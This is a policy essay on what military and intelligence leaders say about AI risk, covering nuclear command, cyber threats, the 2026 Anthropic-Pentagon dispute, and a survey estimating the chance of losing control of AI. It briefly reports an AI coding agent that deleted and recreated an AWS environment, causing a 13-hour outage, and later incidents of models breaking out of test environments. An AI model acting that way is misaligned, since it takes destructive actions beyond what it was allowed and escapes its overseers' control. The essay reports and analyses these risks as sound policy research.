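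The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. An error in one AI model could pass through several others and reach a president as a confident assessment. People under stress tend to trust machines too much, so the error would be harder to catch. An analyst might also use a chatbot for a task unrelated to nuclear weapons, and a colleague might later rely on the result in a nuclear crisis without knowing where it came from. AI agents, which act across several systems with little supervision, would be even harder to predict.

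AI could also be dangerous because it works well. If AI let one country reliably find another's missile submarines, the other could no longer be sure of striking back after an attack, and both would have more reason to strike first in a crisis. Shanahan acknowledges some benefits, such as better early warning and easier verification of arms treaties, but he thinks the risks probably outweigh them where AI greatly shortens the time for nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them.

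General Shanahan wants senior leaders to begin detailed studies now and to have experts attack the systems in tests. He also wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear planning. If the studies show that the combined effects are too dangerous, he would accept bans on particular uses, but he writes that the goal is "not to halt AI adoption". He takes up an argument from Danzig, the former navy secretary, and quotes his warning about accidents and sabotage.

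Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that AI's current path leads to extinction, but grants that his doubt "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. He thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Marcus reprints the response in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Shanahan is much firmer about weapons, calling it "ludicrous" to suggest putting any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal system.

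Shanahan, who also wrote the foreword to a 2026 survey of national security professionals, may be a better model than Browne for a cautious serving officer. He doubts that AI will kill everyone but still discusses the possibility under his own name and rank. An officer who did the same would not have to defend a prediction of doom.

### Intelligence chiefs worry about hackers

General Paul Nakasone led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, and later joined OpenAI's board. In March 2025 he said AI had surprised him most by its speed, according to The Record's *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*. He had left the NSA convinced that AI would mainly help attackers, but AI's defensive performance during the elections had made him less sure. He called for a national AI strategy covering data, energy, semiconductors and talent.

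Nakasone also warned that America's adversaries "have no problems with the absence of a human in the loop", and that this would force difficult choices on the United States. He was open to letting AI find and repair network weaknesses on its own. When asked about letting it make lethal decisions, he was doubtful but did not rule that out permanently. He treats autonomy as a question for policymakers to decide one use at a time, under pressure from rivals.

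By October 2026, Nakasone was saying that intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first computer they entered to others in the network, down from hours in 2018 (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Defenders used to aim to notice an intrusion within one minute, work out a response in ten and carry it out in sixty. If a team still takes an hour, the intruder may already have spread. Nakasone thinks there is a temporary "defender's window" before adversaries make full use of AI against power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure.

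Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and then the Pentagon, also expects the danger to come from attackers. He told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) that the government must get better at collecting and analysing intelligence about potential AI attacks. In the same newsletter, Nakasone called for constantly improving defences instead of a burst of activity after each incident. Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director, warned against completely removing people from the review of AI agents' actions, because defenders need to know who was responsible for a decision and why.

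Axios illustrated Inglis's point with an AI coding agent that took part of Amazon Web Services offline for 13 hours in December 2025. The agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". There was no attacker, so Panetta's remedy, better intelligence about foreign hackers, would not have prevented the outage. The agent did not escape human control for long, and the outage was a minor accident of the kind Danzig had predicted.

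In 2026 Moore told a finance conference that AI developers should slow down while governments and businesses deal with models that can act as very capable hackers, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The conference report, *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*, quotes him as wanting to slow things down "just enough". He added that Chinese models would soon be equally capable. A slowdown that left out Chinese companies would therefore give governments and businesses only a little more time.

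Moore and Nakasone both think defenders have limited time to prepare. Nakasone would use that time to put AI to work on defence as fast as possible, while Moore would try to extend it. These approaches can conflict because a pause in new models could also delay the tools that find and repair weaknesses. Moore's slowdown could end once the software was safer, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence sets much stricter conditions for lifting its ban.

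While still in office, Moore had sounded relaxed about AI, dismissing the idea that it would put services like his out of business, according to TechCentral's *MI6 chief says human intelligence, not AI, is future of spying* (2023). That is a different question from whether AI poses catastrophic risks, so he has not necessarily changed his mind. Intelligence chiefs can also speak out while in office. In December 2026, MI6's serving chief, Blaise Metreweli, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks", according to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), and called for a global agreement, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026).

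### The March 2026 letter on Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies with suspected ties to hostile governments. Contractors and partners would then have to cut ties with Anthropic.

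On 5 March, 35 people wrote to the leaders of Congress's armed services committees to object. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) gives the full text and the names. Eight signatories are retired flag officers, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, former Joint Chiefs vice chairman Admiral William Owens, and Major General Randy Manner. Danzig and two other former service secretaries also signed. Most of the rest came from think tanks, campaign groups, universities and business.

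The signatories asked Congress to write laws on the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. They also asked it to use its oversight powers against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and to consider reserving supply-chain designations for foreign threats. They argued that punishing a company for refusing contract terms would threaten free speech, drive other firms away from government work, and weaken the United States in "an AI race it cannot afford to lose".

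The letter contains nothing about extinction or superintelligence, and its signatories clearly want American AI to advance. It is not evidence that Hayden or Owens fears losing control of a general AI system. The signatories worry about people having too much power over AI, particularly officials who might use it against citizens or bully its makers.

The signatories said their limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "are not fringe positions", citing the Geneva Conventions, the Fourth Amendment, the Pentagon's own policies and support from both parties. Retired officers who sign such a letter can cite laws they once had to follow, while nobody warning about superintelligence can yet cite anything comparable. This may partly explain why eight retired flag officers signed the letter but only one, Mullen, is known to have signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The organisers may also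 have approached different people.

Former defence officials were a minority of the signatories, yet Gizmodo named them first in its headline, *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*. An editor evidently thought that military names would attract readers. The Pentagon still went ahead with the designation, and Anthropic later lost its legal challenge, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

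### Leaders who think delay is the greater danger

Major General Robert Dees, who spent 31 years in the US Army and commanded a division in Korea, drew a different lesson from the quarrel. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) objected that a few private companies now have "effective veto power" over how the United States uses AI. He argued that military competition moves in weeks, so a force that must wait for a company's approval, or could suddenly lose its supplier, gives its enemies openings. China and its partners can instead adapt open-source models such as DeepSeek's to their forces' needs.

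Dees wants the government to invest in secure open-source models that it and its closest allies can control, audit and deploy without a company's permission. He still wants limits, set by elected officials and accountable military leaders, which is close to what the March signatories wanted from Congress. He and the signatories disagree about what a company may refuse to do in the meantime.

When Dees writes that "above all, control matters," he means a government's control over its supplier. Danzig is concerned with people's control over complex machines, and the government could own every part of a model and still be unable to predict what it will do. Open-source release would also give up some of the control Dees wants. He fears what cybercriminals could do with Anthropic's Mythos, but they could copy and alter an open-source model as easily as an ally could. The government could avoid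 this by keeping its model secret, but then the model would not be open-source.

Mullen had made a more general case for speed two years earlier, as a member of the Defense Innovation Board, which gives the Pentagon independent advice. He led its study of how incentives slow the adoption of new technology. Half a dozen members worked on it for four or five months, he told reporters (Defense Writers Group, *Admiral (Ret.) Mike Mullen, Charles Phillips, Defense Innovation Board*, 2024). He presented the results at a public meeting in July 2024 (Defense Innovation Board, 2024). He said there was a good chance that "China will overtake us" if the Pentagon failed to change, and that it needed to deliver new capabilities faster, "almost as if we're at war".

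Mullen blamed the Pentagon's fear of risk more than its lack of ideas. He said innovators often miss out on promotions and good jobs, and many leave in frustration. He wanted senior leaders to protect these "mavericks", give them a career path, and stop rewarding mediocrity. The following month, Mullen argued in *Defense Department incentives need to change if the Mavericks are to survive* (2024) that faster innovation would help keep competition from becoming war, and that there was "no room for hesitation".

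Neither his presentation nor the article mentions AI by name. The connection is clearer in a Defense Innovation Board (2024) memorandum on an April session for the same study, where participants stressed the "urgent need for AI adoption". Mullen was the only board member present. At the July meeting, the next speaker, Alexis Bonnell of the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that America's adversary most wants Americans to be "scared of our own technology". An officer who raised the possibility of AI killing millions at that meeting might have seemed to be encouraging that fear.

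Other former civilian leaders have worked for the same goal. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in the first Trump administration, co-chaired a commission on how the Pentagon could adopt technology faster. The commission's final report is *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues, 2024).

Danzig now argues for moving quickly on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said in July 2025 that the Pentagon does not need a wake-up call about AI and should simply "get out of bed". AI makes it easier both to attack software and to defend it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more in the end, a country that repairs its systems before others attack them will be much safer, and it will lose that advantage if it waits.

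Danzig is sceptical of AGI and superintelligence as concepts because he expects AI to advance quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He also thinks that waiting for them gives officials an excuse to do nothing. As a navy official in the 1990s, he pressed the Joint Staff to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some of its members preferred to wait for a single vaccine against every biological threat, an idea the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg called a fantasy. Danzig thinks the best preparation for an unpredictable future is to build expertise and ties with the leading companies now.

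Danzig's interviewer, Teddy Collins, who had worked at Google DeepMind and in the Biden White House, said officials would tell him that AI was a very big deal and then describe one process that it might speed up by 30%. Danzig agreed that this was part of the same problem. An institution that treats AI as a faster way to do existing work is unlikely to spend much time on the risk of losing control of it.

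The case for speed is strongest in cybersecurity, because hackers will not wait for the Pentagon and cannot use weaknesses that defenders have already repaired. It is weaker for new weapons in general, where Danzig's earlier argument still applies and an American advance may soon reach less careful users. Mullen and Dees give plausible warnings about China but little evidence of how far behind the United States would fall if it spent longer on testing.

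### Can a leader want both speed and a ban?

Mullen called for technology at wartime speed in 2024 and for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. These positions are compatible, because a navy can use AI to schedule repairs or patch software without anyone building a superintelligence. Mullen also told the board that the Pentagon should take "calculated, understood risks", and many supporters of a ban say nobody understands the risks of superintelligence. Shanahan has similarly long combined enthusiasm for military AI with a firm limit on its nuclear role.

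Keeping the two apart would be harder in practice. Collins pointed out to Danzig that the military used to buy a separate system for each task, while a single AI model now performs many. If the Pentagon buys a general model to plan its logistics, the money may also help the developer build a more capable successor. The government would have to decide when developers must stop building more capable models.

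Competition makes that decision harder. If China's progress is a reason to hurry, that reason will seem strongest when a laboratory is close to superintelligence. Someone who wants both speed and a ban has to explain why the United States should compete at every step except the last. Browne's answer would be that an uncontrollable system gives its owner no advantage. Another answer is that rivals could verify each other's restraint, but nobody has yet designed the inspections they would need.

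Danzig's views contain a related tension. In 2018 he wanted the United States to help its opponents prevent accidents. In 2025 he also saw a "huge advantage" in hiding exploits in opponents' software to deter them from attacking. A rival that discovered these exploits would have less reason to share reports of its own accidents.

Mullen has not explained where he would draw the line. A serving officer who wants to raise the subject could still cite him, because his record makes him hard to dismiss as afraid of technology, but a superior who prefers speed can quote him too.

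| Name | Office or rank | Danger named | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Danzig | Former US Navy secretary | Accidents and sabotage as new technology spreads; slow adoption of AI | Safer design, planning for accidents and cooperation with opponents; faster adoption, especially in cybersecurity |
| Jack Shanahan | Retired lieutenant general, US Air Force | AI errors that mislead nuclear decision-makers; premature use in autonomous weapons | Human control of nuclear decisions, detailed studies, disclosure and some prohibitions |
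| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, US Army; former NSA director | Faster cyberattacks, especially from China | Constant improvement of defences and a national AI strategy |
| Leon Panetta | Former CIA director and defense secretary | AI-enabled attacks | Better intelligence about them |
| Richard Moore | Former MI6 chief | AI models that act as very capable hackers | A limited slowdown in AI development |
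| Michael Hayden, William Owens, Randy Manner and five other retired flag officers | Various; Hayden also led the CIA | Misuse of executive power, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Laws and oversight from Congress |
| Robert Dees | Retired major general, US Army | Dependence on private companies; Chinese advantage | Open-source models under government control |
| Mike Mullen (2024) | Retired admiral; former chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Chinese advantage and Pentagon complacency | Faster adoption and more tolerance of calculated risk |
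| Mark Esper | Former US defense secretary | Slow adoption of technology | Reform of how the Pentagon adopts it |

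## What do national security professionals say when they answer anonymously?

Colleagues who keep quiet may not share the views of retired leaders who speak publicly about AI. The best evidence about those colleagues comes from a confidential survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published in September 2026. Most of its 111 respondents had served in government, and the median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. However, the published results do not separate serving officers from civilians or retirees, so they are only indirect evidence of what those officers think.

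### Who took part

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that 111 people completed between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in an interview and the rest online. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. The institute offered $150 to everyone who finished and promised not to attribute any answer to a person or an organisation.

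Most respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, senior staff of the National Security Council, and retired major generals and lieutenant generals, though the report does not give the number of generals. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked for the Defense Department, 36% for the State Department and 21% for an intelligence agency. The Defense Department group comprised about 45 people, presumably including many civilians.

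More than half of respondents named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, while 35% named defence, command and weapons. So the typical respondent was probably a policy official who knew something about AI rather than a former commander.

### Loss of control and mass death

The survey's definitions of AGI and superintelligence were slightly stricter than usual, requiring a system to match or surpass people in every domain, not just most. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each. The median best guess for AGI was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people said AI would never reach it.

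Seventeen respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as an earlier year for a 90% chance than for a 50% chance. The analysts kept only these respondents' best guesses. Some experienced officials are evidently not used to expressing uncertainty in numbers, so small differences between the respondents' probabilities probably mean little.

Respondents disagreed widely about the chance of loss of control. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards the two ends, so few individuals were close to the median of 33%. Still, 87% put the chance at 10% or more.

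The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its own publicity. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), turned the median probability of 33% into 33% of respondents who "expected that scenario to occur", but someone who gives a one-in-three chance expects the scenario not to occur. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, called respondents "very confident" at the launch event that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. At least half of them had put the chance at 33% or lower. The trade press was more careful. DiMolfetta (2026) based the headline of *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* on the 10% threshold.

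It is also unclear what respondents were estimating. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", while the full report leaves out those words and does not print the questionnaire. If the questionnaire left them out too, some respondents may have counted temporary losses of control, such as an AI agent escaping from a test for a few hours, as well as permanent ones.

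Respondents separately estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Forty percent put it at 5% or more, and 26% put it at 10% or more. A majority thought the chance of human extinction within fifty years was below 1%.

These answers are much lower than those on loss of control, even though the catastrophe question covers a longer period and includes deliberate attacks. Many respondents must therefore believe that people could lose control of AI without millions dying. Some may have been thinking of failures that operators eventually contain, like the accidents Richard Danzig predicted in 2018. Others described a slow erosion of oversight, and one worried about "what human skills atrophied" as officials handed work to AI. 39% of respondents put gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats to national security.

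Misuse by adversaries came well ahead of it, at 72%, followed by automated disinformation at 51%. Only 25 people, mostly specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, answered one section, and 70% of them said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapon development or will within three years. Some objected that designing a pathogen is much easier than growing, storing and spreading it. Answering anonymously, these professionals ranked the dangers much as most retired leaders do in public, with adversaries first.

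These estimates are not comparable with those of AI experts, who may look far more alarmed. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a severe cyberattack might do that much financial damage without killing anybody.

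### How the survey reached 61%

The institute's headline finding was that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, then gave the highest chance of catastrophe they would tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. They answered both questions by choosing a range, and the analysts compared each person's estimate with that person's limit.

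Four imaginary respondents show how this works.

| Respondent | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | How the survey counts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 1% to under 5% | Below 1% | Above the limit |
| Colonel | Below 1% | Below 1% | In the same range |
| Diplomat | 10% | 20% or more | Below the limit |
| Lawyer | 10% | Too uncertain to say | Left out |

Two of the three people with usable answers put the risk of a catastrophe at or above the most they would accept, so the headline figure for this group would be 67%. That includes the colonel, who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, but not the diplomat, who thinks one much more likely yet would accept an even greater risk. The figure therefore measures dissatisfaction with the balance of risk and benefit, and it could be very high in a group of people who think the risk is modest but would accept very little.

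In the real survey, only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them (45%) estimated a risk in a higher range than they would accept, nine (16%) chose the same range for both, and 22 (39%) estimated a risk below their limit. The first two groups make up the 61%, which is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of everyone who took the survey.

The nine who chose the same range for both questions are hard to classify, because someone who estimates a 2% risk and would accept 4% gives the same answers as someone who estimates 4% and would accept 2%. Only 25 of the 56, slightly less than half, clearly estimated a higher risk than they would accept.

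People's limits varied widely. While 35% would accept only a chance of catastrophe below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. A limit below 1% is hardly extreme for an event that kills ten million people, since regulators hold nuclear power stations to far lower risks.

The 61% also does not amount to support for a ban. When asked whether AI development should favour speed or safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Respondents were more cautious about AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. Only 10% would give it priority. The report gives no result on prohibiting superintelligence, so it does not show how many respondents would have signed the statement that Mike Mullen and Des Browne signed.

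### Agreement on nuclear weapons

Nearly all respondents (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control the systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Support was lower for limits on other uses of AI, at 70% for barring it from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states, 56% for barring it from using lethal force without human authorisation, and 52% for restrictions on mass surveillance.

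Respondents agreed most widely that a human should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Governments have already accepted this limit in public, and a serving officer risks nothing by supporting it. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved language to that effect in July 2026. Respondents were much more divided on autonomous weapons, which are more contentious because Pentagon policy has never banned them outright.

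In an optional section, 42 people with relevant expertise answered more detailed questions about nuclear weapons. Half worried about integrating current or near-term AI into nuclear command, while 21% were positive. The most common fears were that AI would give wrong or ambiguous advice and that people under time pressure would trust it too much. Jack Shanahan, the retired air force general, had described the same chain of errors in 2025. Some respondents were most concerned about smaller nuclear powers. A state that fears it could not survive a first strike might build a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically, and one that used AI could malfunction.

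### Shanahan and Reiner's foreword

Shanahan wrote the report's foreword with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They compare the project to the work of the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds of the runaway atmospheric fire that Browne also cites. They use the episode to ask how officials weigh the risk of losing control of AI against its benefits, and they call the answers "not comforting".

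They recommend building the capacity, inside and outside government, to test and verify AI systems. About three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, and many complained that the government cannot independently check what AI companies claim. The foreword urges the armed forces to redesign how they fight around AI, rather than asking for a halt, and warns that a side that treats this redesign as optional will respond too slowly.

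Shanahan and Reiner write that the national security community has reached a verdict and "largely gotten right" what the danger is, but that its institutions have failed to act. This fairly describes the answers on testing and nuclear launch. It fits the answers on loss of control poorly, since a quarter of respondents put the chance at 15% or less and another quarter put it at 75% or more. The foreword itself notes that people disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible in time.

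A serving officer may still find the foreword useful. Shanahan doubts that AI will cause extinction, yet he puts his name and rank to a document about mass death and loss of control, and supports it with the answers of more than a hundred other professionals. Nine days after publication, he also joined a public panel on AI governance in Washington that Hendrix moderated (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). An officer can cite the survey without having to defend one retired general's opinion, though a sceptical colleague could reasonably ask how the institute found its respondents.

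### A sample of people already interested in AI

The foreword says the size of the sample was meant to ensure that it was "not overly biased in either direction", but size cannot ensure that. If a survey mostly reaches people who are worried about AI, inviting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of how worried such people are.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more candid, writing that their convenience sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. About 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Military officers who had never thought about AGI would have been unlikely to receive an invitation.

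Responding was also voluntary, and 239 of the 350 invitations produced no completed survey. Some people may have declined because they thought the questions were slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down an earlier survey of AI researchers after reading it because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

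In the worst case, everyone the institute invited who didn't respond would have put the chance of loss of control below 10%. The share who put it at 10% or higher would then drop from 87% to about 28%, assuming all 111 respondents answered that question. The true share is probably somewhere in between, and even 28% would be a sizeable minority of a well-connected professional group.

The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, also has a strong view. It supported the project from its launch on 14 October 2025 (Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025)), and eight days later it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which it had organised. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security, called the survey's results a "wake up call for policymakers". A funder can influence which subjects a survey covers and who is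 willing to answer it, even if it never handles the data.

There are reasons not to dismiss the survey on these grounds. The report says that its four authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and two of them work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting probability estimates. It includes results that would be unwelcome to a campaigner for a ban, such as the low estimates of the probability of extinction and the 29% of respondents who lean towards speed. It also quotes respondents who, like Danzig, reject AGI and superintelligence as useful ideas for policy.

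A greater problem for the question of professional stigma is that neither the main results nor the appendices distinguish military respondents from civilians, or serving officials from former ones, so readers cannot tell which answers came from serving officers. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that many respondents currently serve in the US government, but she did not say how many are in the military. The report mentions that views on AI's opportunities split along professional lines, with most people hoping to prevent conflicts and a vocal minority stressing American primacy, but it gives no numbers for the professions involved.

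The survey closed just before a series of incidents in July and August 2026 in which AI models broke out of their test environments. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

### Why might officials say less in public?

According to the press release, strong anonymous support for mandatory regulation "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". If that is right, professional stigma could be one reason, though the anonymous support is weaker than the press release implies.

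The 93% support reported in the press release comes from the 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, who answered an optional section on cyber risks from AI. About 39 of them favoured some kind of regulatory standard. Roughly 15 preferred a mixture of federal baselines and sector-specific rules, 13 preferred sector-specific standards, and only 11 chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Cybersecurity Dive's *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* (2026) correctly reported that respondents were divided on the approach. Someone who wants separate AI security rules for banks and power companies does not necessarily want superintelligence to be regulated.

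Because the answers are confidential, outsiders cannot compare them with what the same people have said under their own names, and some may already have called for regulation. Still, it is plausible that many officials say less in public than they believe.

Official rules are the most straightforward reason to answer anonymously. Pentagon staff need approval for outside events, and anyone who has held a clearance must keep classified information secret for life. An official whose estimate of the danger depends partly on classified intelligence can give that estimate in a confidential survey but cannot explain it in a newspaper.

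Serving officials may also be reluctant to contradict their leaders. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in the survey report, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told an industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" (The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). A colonel who endorsed such a warning the following week would have been publicly disagreeing with a senior department official.

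Michael's remark could also create stigma, since it makes the fear of extinction sound foolish. But stigma and pressure from superiors need different remedies. A retired admiral might persuade officers that their colleagues won't laugh at them, but could do much less about a superior who has made the department's position clear.

Some respondents may favour regulation in a survey but not campaign for it, because campaigning takes time and makes enemies, and they care more about other things. Respondents ranked adversarial misuse far above the gradual loss of human agency, and they named slow responses to AI-driven threats as the biggest gap in the country's defences. Although 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, respondents gave international coordination the lowest rating of any method for reducing catastrophic risk, and people who doubt that a measure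 will work have less reason to demand it in public.

The survey provides little direct evidence of stigma. The report includes no finding on why people keep quiet, and none of the comments it quotes mention embarrassment or damage to a career. Most respondents who commented on loss of control thought their community did not take it seriously enough. Stigma could cause such neglect, but so could ignorance, and respondents repeatedly complained that senior officials lack technical expertise. One objected that "leadership has focused too much on the risk", which suggests that at least some people discuss AI risk at work. But that person may have meant bias or hacking, which are easier to discuss than extinction.

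The sample is also poorly suited to finding stigma, because most of these people work on AI risk for a living and have already found a respectable way to discuss it. The officers with the most to fear from talking about it were probably never invited or did not reply.

A better survey could distinguish between these explanations. If official rules matter most, former officials without a clearance should speak more freely than serving officials who hold the same beliefs. If stigma matters most, people should underestimate how many of their colleagues share their concern, because few have told one another. If the subject is simply a low priority, people should rank it low even in confidence. The published rankings give some support to the low-priority explanation, and the rules certainly exist, so those two factors probably account for much of the silence. Stigma may add to it, but the existing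 survey cannot show how much.

The institute has invited other researchers to analyse its data. In October, Verma and Karlen (2026) reported in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* that it had also discussed the results with people from industry, government and research.

### Surveys of serving officers

On its event page, the institute calls this the first unclassified survey of national security practitioners (Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026)), so there may have been earlier classified ones. When it started the project, it noted that little empirical research existed on how people in national security see AGI or superintelligence (Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*).

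Surveys limited to the military have asked narrower questions. Lushenko (2026), *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports an October 2023 experiment on what makes officers trust AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions, for example in an escalating crisis. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran it with officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint survey, in which participants judge descriptions of a system whose features vary, so the researcher can work out how much each feature affects their answers.

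The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when a human kept some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Regulatory oversight increased their trust, particularly when it was international, which is some evidence that officers don't see every outside limit on military AI as an obstacle. But these findings are about trust in a tool, and an officer could support oversight without ever having considered whether AI might escape human control.

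Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College weighed largely similar factors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public to examine when people rely too much on an algorithm and when they reject it too readily. None of this work measures belief in catastrophic AI risk, though Lushenko's experiment shows that researchers can reach the officers whose answers would matter most.

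Lushenko also suggests, without testing this, that social pressure is powerful in the armed forces because leaders set the norms for how their subordinates adopt AI. If he is right, even an anonymous survey of officers would partly reflect their commanders' current views, and the answers might change when the commanders do.

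## Why might a serving officer heed a retired one more than an academic?

A retired admiral cannot give serving officers orders or decide who gets promoted, so a warning from one can influence them only indirectly. Officers might believe it because they trust the admiral, or because the admiral has a reputation to lose. The warning might also change what they think their colleagues will tolerate, or give them someone respectable to quote. An academic can do some of these things too, and usually knows more about AI. In experiments on the American public, messages from military figures have modestly shifted some opinions, but nobody appears to have tested how serving officers react to a retired leader's warning about AI catastrophe.

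### Trust in one of their own

People tend to believe members of their own groups, and few occupations create a stronger sense of belonging than the armed forces. A navy captain who has never met Mike Mullen has still done many of the same jobs, and will probably assume that he cares about winning wars and bringing crews home. A computer science professor doesn't start with that trust, and some officers will suspect the professor of disliking the military.

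If shared identity explains the effect, the effect should grow with how much the speaker and listener have in common. Naval officers should respond to Mullen more than army officers do, and both should respond to him more than to Des Browne, who never served. Officers should also become more worried about AI, because trust in the speaker makes the message easier to believe. Whether anyone else has heard the warning should make no difference.

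However, officers may trust a retired leader's character without trusting his knowledge. Mullen retired in 2011, long before today's AI models, and younger officers may think he is out of date about the armed forces as well as the technology. Officers are also used to taking technical questions to specialists rather than to more senior commanders, such as asking an engineer whether a bridge will hold a tank.

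Jost (2023), in *Armies and Influence*, reports two experiments in which Americans deferred especially to leaders with experience in trusted institutions. He argues that such leaders are influential even on issues outside the institution's main area of expertise. Officers may defer less than the public, because they have a better idea of what a general does and doesn't know.

### A reputation at stake

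Economists call a statement a costly signal if someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by making it. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who calls for a ban on superintelligence risks being mocked by old colleagues and perhaps losing some invitations to join company boards, so listeners may conclude that he is serious. An academic who has built a career on AI risk faces no such losses from another warning, and may even benefit from it.

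On this account, a warning should carry more weight when it is out of character. Mullen's signature should impress officers more than Browne's commentary, because Mullen had recently been urging the Pentagon to adopt technology faster, while Browne had spent decades on nuclear disarmament. Mullen also has a record of objecting when retired officers use their rank to support a cause. *Military Campaigns* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2012) reports that after the 2008 election Mullen, then chairman, became the first prominent serving officer to call for retired officers to stop endorsing presidential candidates. Each new signature should also impress officers less than the one before, because signing is safer once others have signed.

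But retired officers risk less by speaking out, because they have no promotion left to lose. Signing a public statement takes a minute, and Mullen gave no reasons that he would have to defend. Some academics have given up more to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. An officer who knows this might reasonably think that Hinton's warning involved a greater sacrifice than Mullen's.

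### What colleagues will think

Serving officers might keep quiet about catastrophic AI risk because each assumes the others find the subject silly. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt a norm but think everyone else accepts it. A retired chief who warns publicly could weaken that assumption by suggesting that others in the profession are worried too. The Center for AI Safety hoped its list of signatures would do the same among researchers.

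Golby, Dropp and Feaver describe a similar inference in their study of election endorsements. They argue that when a campaign puts a row of retired generals on a stage, it implies that many more military people support the candidate, including serving members who aren't allowed to say so.

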